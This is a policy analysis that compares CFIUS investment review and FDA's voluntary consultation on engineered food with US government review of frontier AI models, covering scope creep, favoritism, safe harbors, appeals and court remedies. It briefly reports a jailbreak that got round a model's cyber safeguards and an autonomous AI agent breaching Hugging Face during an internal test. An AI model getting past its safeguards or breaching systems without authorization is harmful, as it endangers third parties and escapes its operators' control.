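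The mix of businesses shows the change more clearly. In 2016 the service sector (here including finance, software and research) and manufacturing each accounted for about 40 percent of notices. By 2025 services accounted for half. Almost half of all filings that year, 166 of 347, involved critical technology. Only 14 involved real estate, though it was one of the most visible additions of 2018. Most declarations remain voluntary. The law required only 51 of the 140 that companies submitted in 2025.

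### What officials added by interpretation

Congress never defined "national security" for foreign investment review. The law lists ten specific factors for officials to weigh and then an eleventh, "such other factors as the President or the Committee may determine to be appropriate." Officials can therefore widen the review without asking Congress, even for a single case.

Some of this growth happened in public. President Biden's executive order of September 2022 directed CFIUS to consider supply chains, cybersecurity, sensitive data, technological leadership and investment trends across a whole industry. The last factor is a departure because it lets officials object to an otherwise harmless purchase on the basis of other purchases in the same industry. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) quotes the Biden administration's claim that "economic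 security is national security" and notes that the first Trump administration made similar statements. If officials take that claim literally, little in business falls outside their review. A commentator quoted by MLex (2026) said in June that the boundary "is clearly expanding," and that a routine-looking deal might now raise questions because it touches computing power, biotechnology or energy.

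Eichensehr and Hwang use "creep" for the whole expansion, including the parts that Congress enacted. Here, mission creep means only expansion that no one with authority approved in a fresh public decision. The acts of 2007 and 2018 and Biden's order are clearly not mission creep in this sense, because each was such a decision. Cases are harder to judge when officials applied a new idea of security to one company and never explained it.

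Grindr is the best-known example. The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought a majority of Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, in 2016 and the rest in 2018, without filing with CFIUS. In 2019 CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership was a security risk, and Kunlun agreed to sell. Grindr was not a defense company, but it held its users' locations, private messages and, in many cases, HIV status. CFIUS gave no public reason, but it was almost certainly worried that a foreign intelligence service could use such data to blackmail a soldier or follow an official.

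Officials could act under existing law, which had covered foreign purchases of control of American businesses since 1988, but their view of what could endanger the country had changed. Congress had moved in the same direction by naming sensitive personal data in the 2018 act, though Kunlun had bought its first stake two years before the act passed. The concern was reasonable, but a foreign buyer in 2016 could have read the statute's list of specific factors without learning that a dating app might be a problem. Kunlun sold Grindr in 2020 for about $600 million, more than twice what it had paid.

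### Ralls and the right to answer

Kunlun complied without a challenge, but Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, went to court. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) gives an unusually full account of how CFIUS treated a company it had decided to stop.

In March 2012 Ralls, a company owned by executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. It wanted to show Sany's turbines to American customers. Three of the sites were within seven miles of restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing practice, and the fourth was inside it. Ralls moved the fourth after the Navy objected, but the new site was still inside the restricted airspace.

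Ralls filed its notice on June 28, about three months after the purchase. It answered officials' questions and gave them a presentation. On July 25 CFIUS ordered it to stop construction, clear its stored equipment by July 30 and stay off the sites. A second order barred it from selling the projects until it had removed everything, including the concrete foundations. On September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell within 90 days. According to *The Ralls Case* (Plotkin, Fagan and Wakely, 2013), this was only the second time a president had used the power to block an acquisition. The government had not shown Ralls the evidence or told it what the danger was.

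The law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings. The appeals court accepted this but held that it could still review whether the government had followed a fair procedure before taking someone's property. It ruled that Ralls should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, notes that no federal court had considered the question before.

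The government made two arguments in reply that matter for any voluntary scheme. It said that Ralls owned the projects subject to a known risk of a presidential veto, and that Ralls had given up its protection by not seeking approval beforehand. The court rejected both. It held that Ralls's property rights were complete when the purchase closed, and that the government couldn't weaken them by announcing that it might take the property later. Ralls also hadn't waived its protection, because the rules allowed a company to file before closing, after closing, or not at all.

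The victory had limits. CFIUS handed over 3,487 pages of unclassified documents in November 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review of*. But a Mondaq commentary observed at the time that the case had not changed the order to sell. The right to see documents covers only unclassified material, so officials can keep the decisive part of a case secret.

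The ruling also left open whether officials had shown favoritism. Government lawyers conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the restricted airspace, and Ralls claimed there were dozens or even hundreds. Ralls's Chinese ownership or its site inside the airspace might explain why officials singled it out, but they had stated no criterion. The trial court held that the law barred it from hearing Ralls's complaint of unequal treatment by the president.

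Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the Ralls opinion, dissented twelve years later when the same court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Lutnick's letter restricting Fable 5 gave Anthropic as little explanation as CFIUS had given Ralls. But it isn't settled whether the Ralls right would apply, because the letter rested on export-control law, which has its own limits on judicial review.

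### The golden share in U.S. Steel

CFIUS can also let a deal proceed on conditions, which it calls mitigation. In 2025 it used mitigation agreements to clear 15 notices, about 7 percent of the total, and by the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Many of the terms directly address the security risk. For example, a company might have to keep its data in the United States, separate its computer networks or restrict foreign visitors. Other terms affect how the company is managed, such as requirements to have a director approved by the government or to consult officials before certain business decisions.

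The conditions on U.S. Steel went beyond anything on that list. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, as did Joe Biden and Donald Trump during an election campaign in which Pennsylvania, the company's home state, was expected to be close. CFIUS could not reach a consensus and left the decision to Biden, who blocked the deal in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, after Nippon Steel had accepted a security agreement. CFIUS's annual report lists an unnamed deal that matches this one. A president prohibited it in 2025, and CFIUS then reviewed it again and adopted a mitigation agreement.

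Under the settlement, the government received a "golden share," a single share with special voting rights and no claim on profits. U.S. Steel needs the consent of the president or his designee to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, close certain plants early or reduce its promised $11 billion investment. Officials soon used this leverage. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the company had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick told it the president would object.

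Some of these terms are plausibly about security. Since 1988, the statutory factors have included the ability of American industry to supply the armed forces, and a closed steel mill is hard to reopen in a war. The connection to national defense is much less clear for U.S. Steel's name or the city of its head office. Those terms look like regional and industrial policy, and officials obtained them because Nippon Steel needed their permission to buy the company.

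The golden share is therefore an odd case for the mission creep test. Trump approved the deal openly, and the companies publicly described the government's rights. But Congress gave officials the power to set conditions so they could address security risks from a purchase, and there was no public debate about using that power to supervise plant closures. The government's annual report mentions the agreement in one sentence and doesn't describe its terms.

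### New threats and political bargains

Supporters of a wider review argue that the ways of doing harm have changed. In 1988 a hostile state that wanted to weaken American defenses might have bought a weapons supplier. Now it can also learn a great deal from a database of medical records, or from a minority stake that comes with access to a company's engineers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *CFIUS* defends the committee's greater reach on these grounds, citing deals in health care, sensitive data and emerging technology. The intelligence agencies judge it "extremely likely" that foreign governments will use a range of methods to obtain critical American technology. Outsiders can't check all of this evidence, since the agencies said they could not meaningfully summarize in public whether anyone is coordinating purchases of such companies. Still, Congress has accepted the argument for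 wider investment review twice, and it has not done the same for AI review.

Critics worry more about how officials use these powers than about how far they extend. By law, CFIUS must keep companies' information confidential, in most cases including the fact that they filed. This protects trade secrets and encourages candor, but it also prevents a company bargaining over conditions from finding out what officials accepted from a similar buyer. Delay puts further pressure on companies. When CFIUS proposes terms late in an investigation, the parties often withdraw and refile to get more time, and each new notice restarts the clock while their financing ages. Parties withdrew 58 of the 2025 notices during the investigation phase, mostly after officials had told them that the deal posed a risk. Under Ralls, companies have a right to see evidence but not to have a judge decide whether the conditions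 make sense, which limits the protection against politicization that Wang sees in judicial review.

American companies can also use the review for their own ends. Westbrook (2019), in *Securing the Nation or Entrenching the Board?*, asks whether the review protects the country or the directors of takeover targets. In January 2018 the chip designer Qualcomm, resisting a hostile bid from Singapore-based Broadcom, itself filed a notice about the bid. Trump blocked the takeover that March, which was the outcome Qualcomm's board wanted. Officials said they feared Broadcom would cut research and let China's Huawei lead in mobile networks, a concern that fits the statutory factor on technological leadership.

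CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of filings in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days lost to government shutdowns, and the great majority of deals went through without conditions, so these cases don't show that bargaining is normal. Politics is most likely to matter in the few large deals that voters and presidents have heard of, and frontier AI review consists almost entirely of similarly prominent cases.

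### What carries over to AI review

| Feature | CFIUS | US review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order and private agreements |
| Time limits | 45 days, a further 45, then 15 for the president | 30 days of government access, with no deadline for designation |
| Effect of clearance | Safe harbor from further review | No published protection |
| Power to block | The president, who must announce the decision | None in the order, but officials used export controls on Fable 5 |
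| Company's right to reply | Unclassified evidence, under Ralls | No enforceable right under the order |
| Public record | Yearly figures on filings, timing and outcomes | No regular figures |

CFIUS and frontier AI review both ask companies to come forward voluntarily, while the government keeps the power to act against those that don't. Both rely on the term "national security," which officials can broaden, and both negotiate privately with one company at a time. CFIUS has begun a fast track for "known investors" who supply detailed information in advance. Like trusted-partner status, it rewards organizations that officials already know, so it matters a great deal who can qualify.

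The safe harbor is the most important thing that AI developers lack. Foreign buyers accept CFIUS review because clearance ends the matter. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable 5 before its launch, yet lost the model three days after launch. The difference has a practical basis, since a purchase happens once, while people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. A permanent safe harbor for a model would be reckless, but that doesn't rule out a limited one that lasts until someone reports a new and serious flaw.

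The two schemes also carry different risks of favoritism. Congress told CFIUS to treat foreign buyers differently from American ones, and CFIUS seldom reviews rival bidders from the same country at the same time. AI review covers a handful of American companies that compete for the same customers, so delaying one immediately helps another.

Legal rules have not kept politics out of CFIUS reviews. CFIUS reviewed Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel under a statute with fixed deadlines, and the president's decision was announced publicly. Nippon Steel still gave the White House a say over plant closures to complete the purchase. A developer with a finished model and an approaching launch date would be under similar pressure, without knowing when the government had to answer.

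## US voluntary consultation on genetically engineered food

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a voluntary review of food from genetically engineered plants since 1994. Its scientists consult with the plants' developers before the food goes on sale, and they ask much the same questions about a gene-edited soybean today as they asked about a tomato then. The program has changed much less than CFIUS, which reviews far more kinds of deals now than it did in 1975. Critics mostly complain that FDA does too little.

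### The 1992 policy and the closing letter

FDA's *Statement of Policy* (1992) announced that the agency would judge a food by its characteristics, regardless of how it was bred. A potato with dangerous levels of a natural toxin would be unlawful whether the breeder had crossed two plants or inserted a gene. FDA expected most of the added substances to be proteins, fats and carbohydrates much like those people already ate, and presumed that these were "generally recognized as safe," a legal category for substances that need no approval. A substance that differed significantly from anything in the food supply, such as a new protein sweetener, would probably need formal approval as a food additive.

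For everything else, FDA encouraged developers to consult it informally before selling. It published a procedure in 1996 and revised it in 1997. FDA (1997) asks for a summary of the developer's own safety assessment. The summary covers where the new genes came from, what they do, how much new protein the plant makes, and whether that protein could be toxic or cause allergies. It also compares the food's nutrients and natural toxicants with those of ordinary varieties. FDA estimates that a submission takes 150 hours to prepare on average.

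A team that usually includes a molecular biologist, a chemist and a toxicologist reads the summary. Within four weeks its chair asks the members whether the developer has missed anything, but the procedure sets no deadline for completing the consultation. The team looks for any unresolved issue that would force FDA to take legal action if the food went on sale, and does not conduct "a comprehensive scientific review" of the data.

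If the team finds no unresolved issues, FDA sends the developer a letter. According to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, the agency uses the letter to say that it has no questions about the developer's assessment and to remind the developer that it is still legally responsible for the food's safety. FDA does not certify that the food is safe, and it can still act against the food later.

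### Why developers take part

FDA had completed more than 45 consultations by January 2001 and 184 by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019). That is roughly seven or eight a year throughout.

Participation seems to have been close to complete. FDA said in its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) that it believed every developer with a bioengineered food on the American market had consulted it first. It now says only that developers "routinely participate." FDA might not hear about a company that skipped the process, so neither statement proves that participation was complete. *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA*, a 2002 statement from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, reports that Monsanto may have inadvertently marketed an engineered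 canola without consulting FDA. That would not have broken any rule, because consultation was voluntary.

The threat of enforcement behind the voluntary program comes from much older food law. Since 1938, FDA has had the power to act against food containing an added substance that may injure health. It can seize the food, seek an injunction or pursue a criminal prosecution. If a company decides for itself that a new ingredient needs no approval and FDA later disagrees, the agency can stop sales of the ingredient.

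Unlike the threat facing AI developers, this one is tied to selling unlawful food, not to refusing a consultation, so a company that skips consultation and sells safe food has nothing to fear from the law. Companies consult because FDA's scientists might notice a problem while it is still cheap to fix. FDA estimated in 2001 that preparing a formal notice and keeping the records would cost $21,411. If withdrawing a crop would cost the developer $50 million (an invented figure), consulting would only need to lower the chance of a withdrawal by about 1 in 2,300 to pay for itself.

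Developers also had to consider their customers, the food companies that sell these crops under their own names. The Food Marketing Institute (2001), which represents food retailers, supported requiring developers to notify FDA about every such crop. So did the grocery manufacturers and food processors quoted by Food Engineering, though the processors opposed requiring FDA approval. This is indirect evidence, because a trade group can support a rule while its members keep buying unreviewed crops. But a seed company would have taken a commercial risk by skipping a review that its customers had publicly endorsed.

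### The notification rule that stalled

FDA held three public meetings on its policy in 1999 and received more than 35,000 written comments. Some people worried that companies would stop consulting FDA. Others objected that FDA disclosed consultations only after they had finished.

In January 2001, FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before a food went on sale. In a letter that March, FDA (2001) said it would announce each notice when it began evaluating it and post a copy online. Developers would still not need FDA's approval. FDA expected the added requirements to cost companies that already consulted it a total of $16,604 to $67,444 a year.

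The Biotechnology Industry Organization (2001), the developers' trade body, welcomed the proposal as a way to maintain consumer confidence, but FDA let it stall. By May 2002, consumer and environmental groups and the Whole Foods grocery chain were asking the government to finish the rule, but FDA's 2002 plan postponed further work until 2003. FDA never adopted the rule, and the program is still voluntary.

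FDA may have left the rule unfinished because it saw little to gain from requiring what nearly every developer already did. Neither the cost nor industry opposition explains the outcome well. Finishing the rule would have given the program a new power, but this would not have been mission creep, because FDA published the proposal with its reasons and invited comments.

### Missing data and unanswered requests

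The most detailed outside check on the program is *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net* (2003), which examined 14 of the 53 consultations that FDA had completed by 2001. Gurian-Sherman, a former Environmental Protection Agency scientist, wrote it while working for the Center for Science in the Public Interest.

FDA asked for more information in six of the 14 cases, and in three of those the developer did not supply it. One of these three cases involved two types of Monsanto corn. FDA asked for data on the nutrients in the leaves and stalks, which cattle eat, but Monsanto had none for one type. FDA then said it had no further questions about the grain from that type, but did not say the same about the rest of the plant.

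In the second case, the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy supplied only part of the data FDA wanted on its corn as cattle feed. It argued that a nutritional change would have shown up in how the plants grew. FDA's veterinary staff still thought more analysis would strengthen the assessment, but the agency closed the file. Another corn developer declined to add minimum and maximum values to its nutritional data, saying they would not help.

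Gurian-Sherman also found obvious errors that FDA had missed in three files. One company claimed that people were already exposed to a viral protein it had added to tomatoes and cantaloupes, but the papers it cited did not support this.

His sample was not random, and six requests, three of them refused, are too few to estimate a general rate. Two of the refusals concerned animal feed, and he accepted that the crops then on sale appeared safe. Reason's *A "Moderate" Prohibition*, an opinion piece, disputes the study and treats the approval system it recommended as an attempt to block crop biotechnology. The correspondence shows that FDA could not compel developers to answer its requests in a consultation, whether or not such a system would go too far. FDA's main alternative was to treat the crop as a food additive, which was a drastic step if the developer had only left out a table of nutrients.

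### New routes for gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. In February 2019, FDA completed its first consultation on a gene-edited plant, a soybean that the company Calyxt had altered to produce more oleic acid. This was adaptation rather than mission creep, because FDA's 1992 policy already covered new plant varieties made by any technique.

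In 2024 FDA added a lighter option than a full consultation, a voluntary meeting at which a developer describes its gene-edited plant. FDA does not treat this meeting as an evaluation. FDA still suggests a full consultation for foods with certain risk-based characteristics, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Issues Guidance on Voluntary Premarket Engagement*. Karen Ellis Carr, a food and drug lawyer quoted in FoodNavigator-USA's *FDA guidance on foods derived from gene-edited plants ‘doubles down’ on view* (2024), said FDA had "essentially doubled down" on its 1992 policy.

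FDA had extended the program once before. Experimental plants can accidentally get into the food supply during field trials, so in 2006 the agency invited developers to submit new proteins for an early check. FDA's *Recommendations for the Early Food Safety Evaluation of New Non-Pesticidal Proteins* limited the check to whether a protein could be toxic or cause an allergic reaction. Both extensions served the program's original purpose and were announced in published guidance.

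### What kept the scope stable

FDA's existing statutory power partly explains why the consultation's scope didn't grow. FDA could already act against unsafe food, so it didn't need to use the consultation as leverage. But this can't be the whole explanation, since CFIUS also has statutory power and its scope grew anyway.

The narrowness of FDA's question probably matters more. An FDA reviewer has to connect a concern to something in food law, such as a toxin, an allergen, a lost nutrient or an unapproved additive, while CFIUS officials only have to connect theirs to the undefined term "national security." FDA also shares oversight of biotechnology with the Agriculture Department and the Environmental Protection Agency under a 1986 framework, so FDA staff had less reason to take on questions about pesticides.

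The fight over labeling tested this limit. Many people wanted special labels on all genetically engineered food. FDA could have asked developers to agree to such labels before it closed their files, and some would probably have accepted them to get their letters. But it had said in 1992 that labels did not normally have to disclose the method of breeding. It covered voluntary labels in separate guidance and kept general labeling demands out of the consultations.

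Published files make it harder for officials to stray from the question under review unnoticed. Under the 1997 procedure, staff must record phone calls, meetings and letters in a numbered file, and the chair must write a memo explaining the outcome. FDA's public inventory, *Final Biotechnology Consultations*, lists every completed case with the crop and its new trait. If officials began asking about seed prices or a company's politics, they would risk leaving evidence that a competitor or journalist could find.

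FDA published only part of the record in the early years, however. Gurian-Sherman needed the Freedom of Information Act to get some of his material, and FDA disclosed consultations only once they were over. The scope of review was stable in those years too, which suggests that the narrow question did more than publication to keep it stable. Publication has been more useful for exposing weak reviews, as his study shows.

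The technology may also have made it easier for FDA to keep its review narrow. Gurian-Sherman noted that the early crops typically contained only one or two new proteins, so the original questions continued to fit. Frontier AI models gain new abilities within months, so a list of questions as specific as FDA's would have to be publicly revised more often.

### Restraint or deference

The program may have stayed narrow because that suited the industry. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration’s Genetically Engineered*, argues that FDA wrote its 1992 policy despite critical gaps in knowledge. Nobody knew whether genetic engineering caused more unintended changes than ordinary breeding, and FDA could not identify methods for detecting unexpected allergens or toxicants. A second article, *Science, Law, and Politics in FDA’s Genetically Engineered Foods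 Policy* (Pelletier, 2005), reports that researchers had done little work on unintended changes. FDA therefore had little evidence for presuming that most of the new substances were safe.

FDA's letters also support this view. The agency writes that "it is our understanding" that the developer has concluded its food needs no premarket review, which leaves the safety judgment with the company. BIO (2017), the same biotechnology trade body under its later name, said the process had worked well and that its members did not find the information requests "unduly burdensome."

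But FDA asked for more data in nearly half the files Gurian-Sherman read, and it withheld its usual assurance from part of one Monsanto crop. It also proposed a compulsory rule. In 1994, outside experts on two of its advisory committees had agreed that the consultations gave an appropriate level of oversight for the foods then under development.

The consultations' narrow scope kept officials from using them for other purposes, but it also spared companies some questions that a more demanding regulator would have asked. FDA could have required full data on toxins and allergens without widening that scope, so it could have been stricter about getting answers and still avoided mission creep.

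### Costs and review times

All the submissions that FDA had finished evaluating by 2001 came from only 11 companies and three universities. Most of the companies were multinationals with annual sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and FDA could say only that at least one was small.

The cost of the paperwork is unlikely to explain this. A notice at $21,411 would equal about 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company with $5 million in sales and 0.01 percent for one with $200 million, and FDA found that a compulsory rule would have a significant effect on small businesses. Still, the sum is modest for a product that can require 5 to 10 years of field trials. Safety testing costs more, but FDA held that developers needed the test results anyway to comply with food law. The combined demands of three agencies may have given large companies an advantage that FDA's consultation alone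 did not.

Large companies could also have benefited from faster reviews. The dates that Gurian-Sherman collected allow a rough check:

| Crop | Developer | Submitted | Completed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soybean | Monsanto | January 20, 1994 | January 27, 1995 | 372 |
| Slow-ripening tomato | Monsanto | August 23, 1994 | April 5, 1995 | 225 |
| Slow-ripening cherry tomato | Agritope | September 21, 1994 | March 20, 1996 | 546 |
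| Insect-resistant corn | Monsanto | June 6, 1996 | September 25, 1996 | 111 |
| Male-sterile radicchio | Bejo Zaden | May 20, 1997 | October 22, 1997 | 155 |

The two tomatoes are the closest comparison. Agritope and Monsanto submitted them within a month of each other, and Agritope, a much smaller company, waited more than twice as long. But its tomato contained a protein from a virus and Monsanto's contained one from a bacterium, so the safety questions were different. Agritope's file also includes a data summary from 1996, so FDA may have spent part of that time waiting for the company. The radicchio, from a Dutch seed company, completed the consultation much faster than Monsanto's soybean. These few cases don't show that FDA favored Monsanto, and anyone who suspects it did can request the files and look for the reasons some consultations took longer.

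## Safeguards and what each would have changed

FDA's food consultations stayed narrow largely because reviewers had to connect each concern to something in food law. Congress could put a similar limit on frontier AI review with a closed list of the risks that officials may test for. Anyone who wanted to test for something else would have to ask lawmakers, in public, to amend the list. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, names its subjects in this way. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, reviews would cover serious cyber threats and assistance with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

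### Fixing the subject and publishing the rules

A closed list would have stopped officials from using a document the public can't read to widen the June order's subject from cyber capabilities to any "risk to national security". If it covered all of CAISI's evaluations, it would also have ruled out the price comparison in the DeepSeek report. It would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the issue was a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which any sensible list would cover. The list also can't include a catch-all like the last CFIUS factor.

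A fixed list of risks may leave out new dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A list written a year earlier might have covered criminal use of a model but not actions a model takes without being asked. Congress could let officials add a risk by public notice, and the addition would lapse after one year unless lawmakers confirmed it.

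A developer can't learn from a list of subjects how long review will take or who may receive its model. Officials could publish those rules and put only the test questions and the threshold in a classified annex. For trusted partners, the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish "function-based criteria" in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what an organization does, such as running a water system, so a rural hospital could check whether it qualified even if no developer had put it on a customer list.

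Published criteria might also have prevented the quarrel over the organizations Anthropic added to the Mythos program without approval. With a written rule on foreign ties, Anthropic would have known which customers to leave out, or had a standard to cite if it disagreed.

Companies would try to fit the criteria; a software firm, for example, might start calling itself a supplier to critical infrastructure. Foreign spies could use the same criteria to guess which organizations hold an unreleased model. The annex could also grow until little remained public, and officials have already given conflicting accounts of whether the framework is classified. Congress would therefore have to specify what may go in the annex.

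### Dividing the work and opening it to more developers

If one body sets the threshold and another applies it, a mistake or a bias affects the result only if both fail to catch it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers as outside assessors, while federal agencies still make the final decision. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They also have secure facilities, which partly answers Gottheimer's objection that outside testing groups lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews.

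Assessors like these could have resolved much of the argument over Fable 5. A center with Amazon's report and access to several models could have tested Anthropic's claim that other public models gave the same help. The center would very likely have needed more than the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had, so officials would need to wait for the second opinion before restricting a model, or let the restriction lapse if none arrived.

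The Federation admits that assessors would add time and expense. If a center needed ten days after the government's 30, review would take a third longer. The Defense Department's role is a harder problem, because it would sponsor the assessors while fighting Anthropic in court. The centers would be independent of developers but not of the department, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for a different sponsor.

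Small and open-source developers mainly lacked information in 2026. Officials could have opened the August 4 briefing to any developer, or sent the framework to anyone who asked, and a startup could then have decided whether to join. Equal access to testing is harder to provide. Suppose the government can run two 30-day reviews at a time, or about 24 a year. If developers submit 36 models in a year, a third will wait until the next year, and whoever decides the order can favor a friend. Reviewing models in order of arrival would prevent this, but a harmless model might then delay the review of a dangerous one.

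Developers can have equal access without having equal duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A startup can check both figures for itself, so officials have little room for favoritism. But a developer that gives away a powerful open-weight model may never earn $500 million from it, so the bill could fail to cover a model that can't be recalled after release.

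### Reasons, appeals and limits on use

Written reasons would have made the most difference to Anthropic in June. Lutnick gave none in his letter, while officials gave reporters several different ones. A requirement to state the finding, the evidence and the steps that would end the restriction in the letter would have forced officials to decide which problem they were solving. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision. Export rules already allow some appeals within the Commerce Department, but those go to an under secretary who works for Lutnick.

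A right of appeal doesn't have to delay an emergency order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a November 2026 proposal by California's Government Operations Agency, advised by outside experts, to let state officials halt a model on "compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat." The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterward. Under these rules, officials in June might have required Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report, but they would have struggled to justify a full shutdown if other public models did offer the same help.

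A written account of a jailbreak can also serve as instructions for using it, so the developer would have to receive the details in confidence. Appeals favor companies that can afford lawyers. Officials who expect an appeal may also wait too long for stronger evidence in an emergency.

A limit on how officials use confidential test results would let them repair flaws and warn of threats, but not choose suppliers or build an enforcement case. It would probably have changed little in 2026, since no public evidence shows that CAISI gave test results to a purchasing office, and the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon after the model was public. The main benefit would be candor, because a developer with a written guarantee has less reason to hide weaknesses from testers.

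Under that guarantee, another agency could buy an AI agent that CAISI knows attackers can easily hijack, which would be absurd. Letting the buyer commission its own test would mostly solve this but would duplicate work. A developer that lied to testers should also lose the guarantee's protection.

### Auditing the reviewers and setting an end date

The EPA's inspector general and the GAO both found problems that program staff had missed or tolerated. An auditor with security clearance could do the same for AI review by comparing every model's score, waiting time and list of partners. The auditor could then apply the favoritism test even when the criterion is secret. For example, the auditor could report whether GPT-5.6 was above the Mythos bar, and therefore whether OpenAI and Anthropic were comparable when officials treated them differently.

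Audits tend to come late. The inspector general reported on Performance Track in 2007, seven years after the program opened. It would also be hard to publish the results without exposing a company's secrets, because there are so few developers that competitors could often guess whose model had waited 70 days.

With an expiry date, the scheme would end unless Congress or the president publicly renewed it, even if nobody had found a problem. Officials seeking renewal would have to explain how the scheme had changed. In CAISI's case, that would have included the instruction to stop publishing and the informal reporting to the White House. EPA officials might have had to show results from Performance Track well before a critic took over the agency. But experts may leave as the date approaches, developers may delay joining, and lobbyists get another chance to bargain. The date also achieves nothing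 if lawmakers renew the scheme without a hearing.

### What courts can do now

American frontier review has almost none of these protections in law, so a developer would have to rely on more general rules to resist pressure today. The oldest relevant case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer would usually visit afterward. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court treated the system as unconstitutional censorship even though distributors were legally free to ignore the lists.

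The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. They asked whether, in context, a person could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Officials may still criticize and persuade. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from paying damages, so a plaintiff may gain little even when a court lets such a claim proceed.

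These rulings would protect a developer if officials threatened it over a model's political opinions. They are less useful if officials ask a developer to delay a model because of its cyber skills, since the purpose would be security and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects releasing a model. Anthropic's successful retaliation claim in California concerned the company's own speech about policy, not its models.

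In both cases, someone other than the pressured company sued. The publishers sued over threats to a distributor, and the NRA sued over threats to insurers. So a customer or partner might be able to sue when a developer is too afraid to. But in *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court turned away people who blamed the government for social media companies' removal of posts. They couldn't adequately trace the harm to officials, which is even harder to do when the requests are secret.

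The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but generally only after "final agency action." Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and the decision must determine rights or have legal consequences. A request to hold back GPT-5.6 would probably fail the second requirement, because OpenAI could legally have refused. Designating a model as a covered frontier model might fail it too, since the designation leads only to voluntary steps. The president's own decisions fall outside the act, because the Supreme Court has held that he is not an agency.

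A safe harbor could give AI developers a better chance of challenging a refusal in court. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed a company to challenge a finding that its land contained protected waters, partly because the opposite finding would have shielded it from government lawsuits for five years. If clearance gave an AI developer similar protection, a refusal would have legal consequences.

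Lutnick's letter was clearly an order, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still raise constitutional claims, including the right to fair procedure in *Ralls*, or argue that officials plainly exceeded the statute. The second argument seldom works. A Chinese textile company made it after the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company. A ruling may also come too late. The controls on Fable 5 lasted about 19 days, while the California court took almost six months to reach its August ruling on the Pentagon's designation. A judge can suspend an order within days, but is likely to hesitate when officials say national security is at stake.

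### Would a mandate be fairer?

Courts offer so little help partly because review is voluntary, which is one reason to want a statute. Loesel (2026) argues the opposite in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, because if companies need approval before they can earn money from a model, an administration can demand concessions, and a later one can demand worse. He cites China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started to withhold approval until models met the government's ideological standards. Loesel wants Washington to keep using CAISI's voluntary tests, and Ball and Frazier proposed much the same that week.

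Loesel was writing in May, a month before officials took Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic belonged to a voluntary scheme, yet it made concessions to get the model back on the market. Officials' leverage came from export-control law, which exists whether or not testing is voluntary. But a licensing law would give them this leverage at every release instead of only in a crisis. The U.S. Steel case also shows that a statute with fixed deadlines doesn't stop officials from imposing political conditions. Loesel's warning about mandates is therefore better supported than his confidence in voluntary review.

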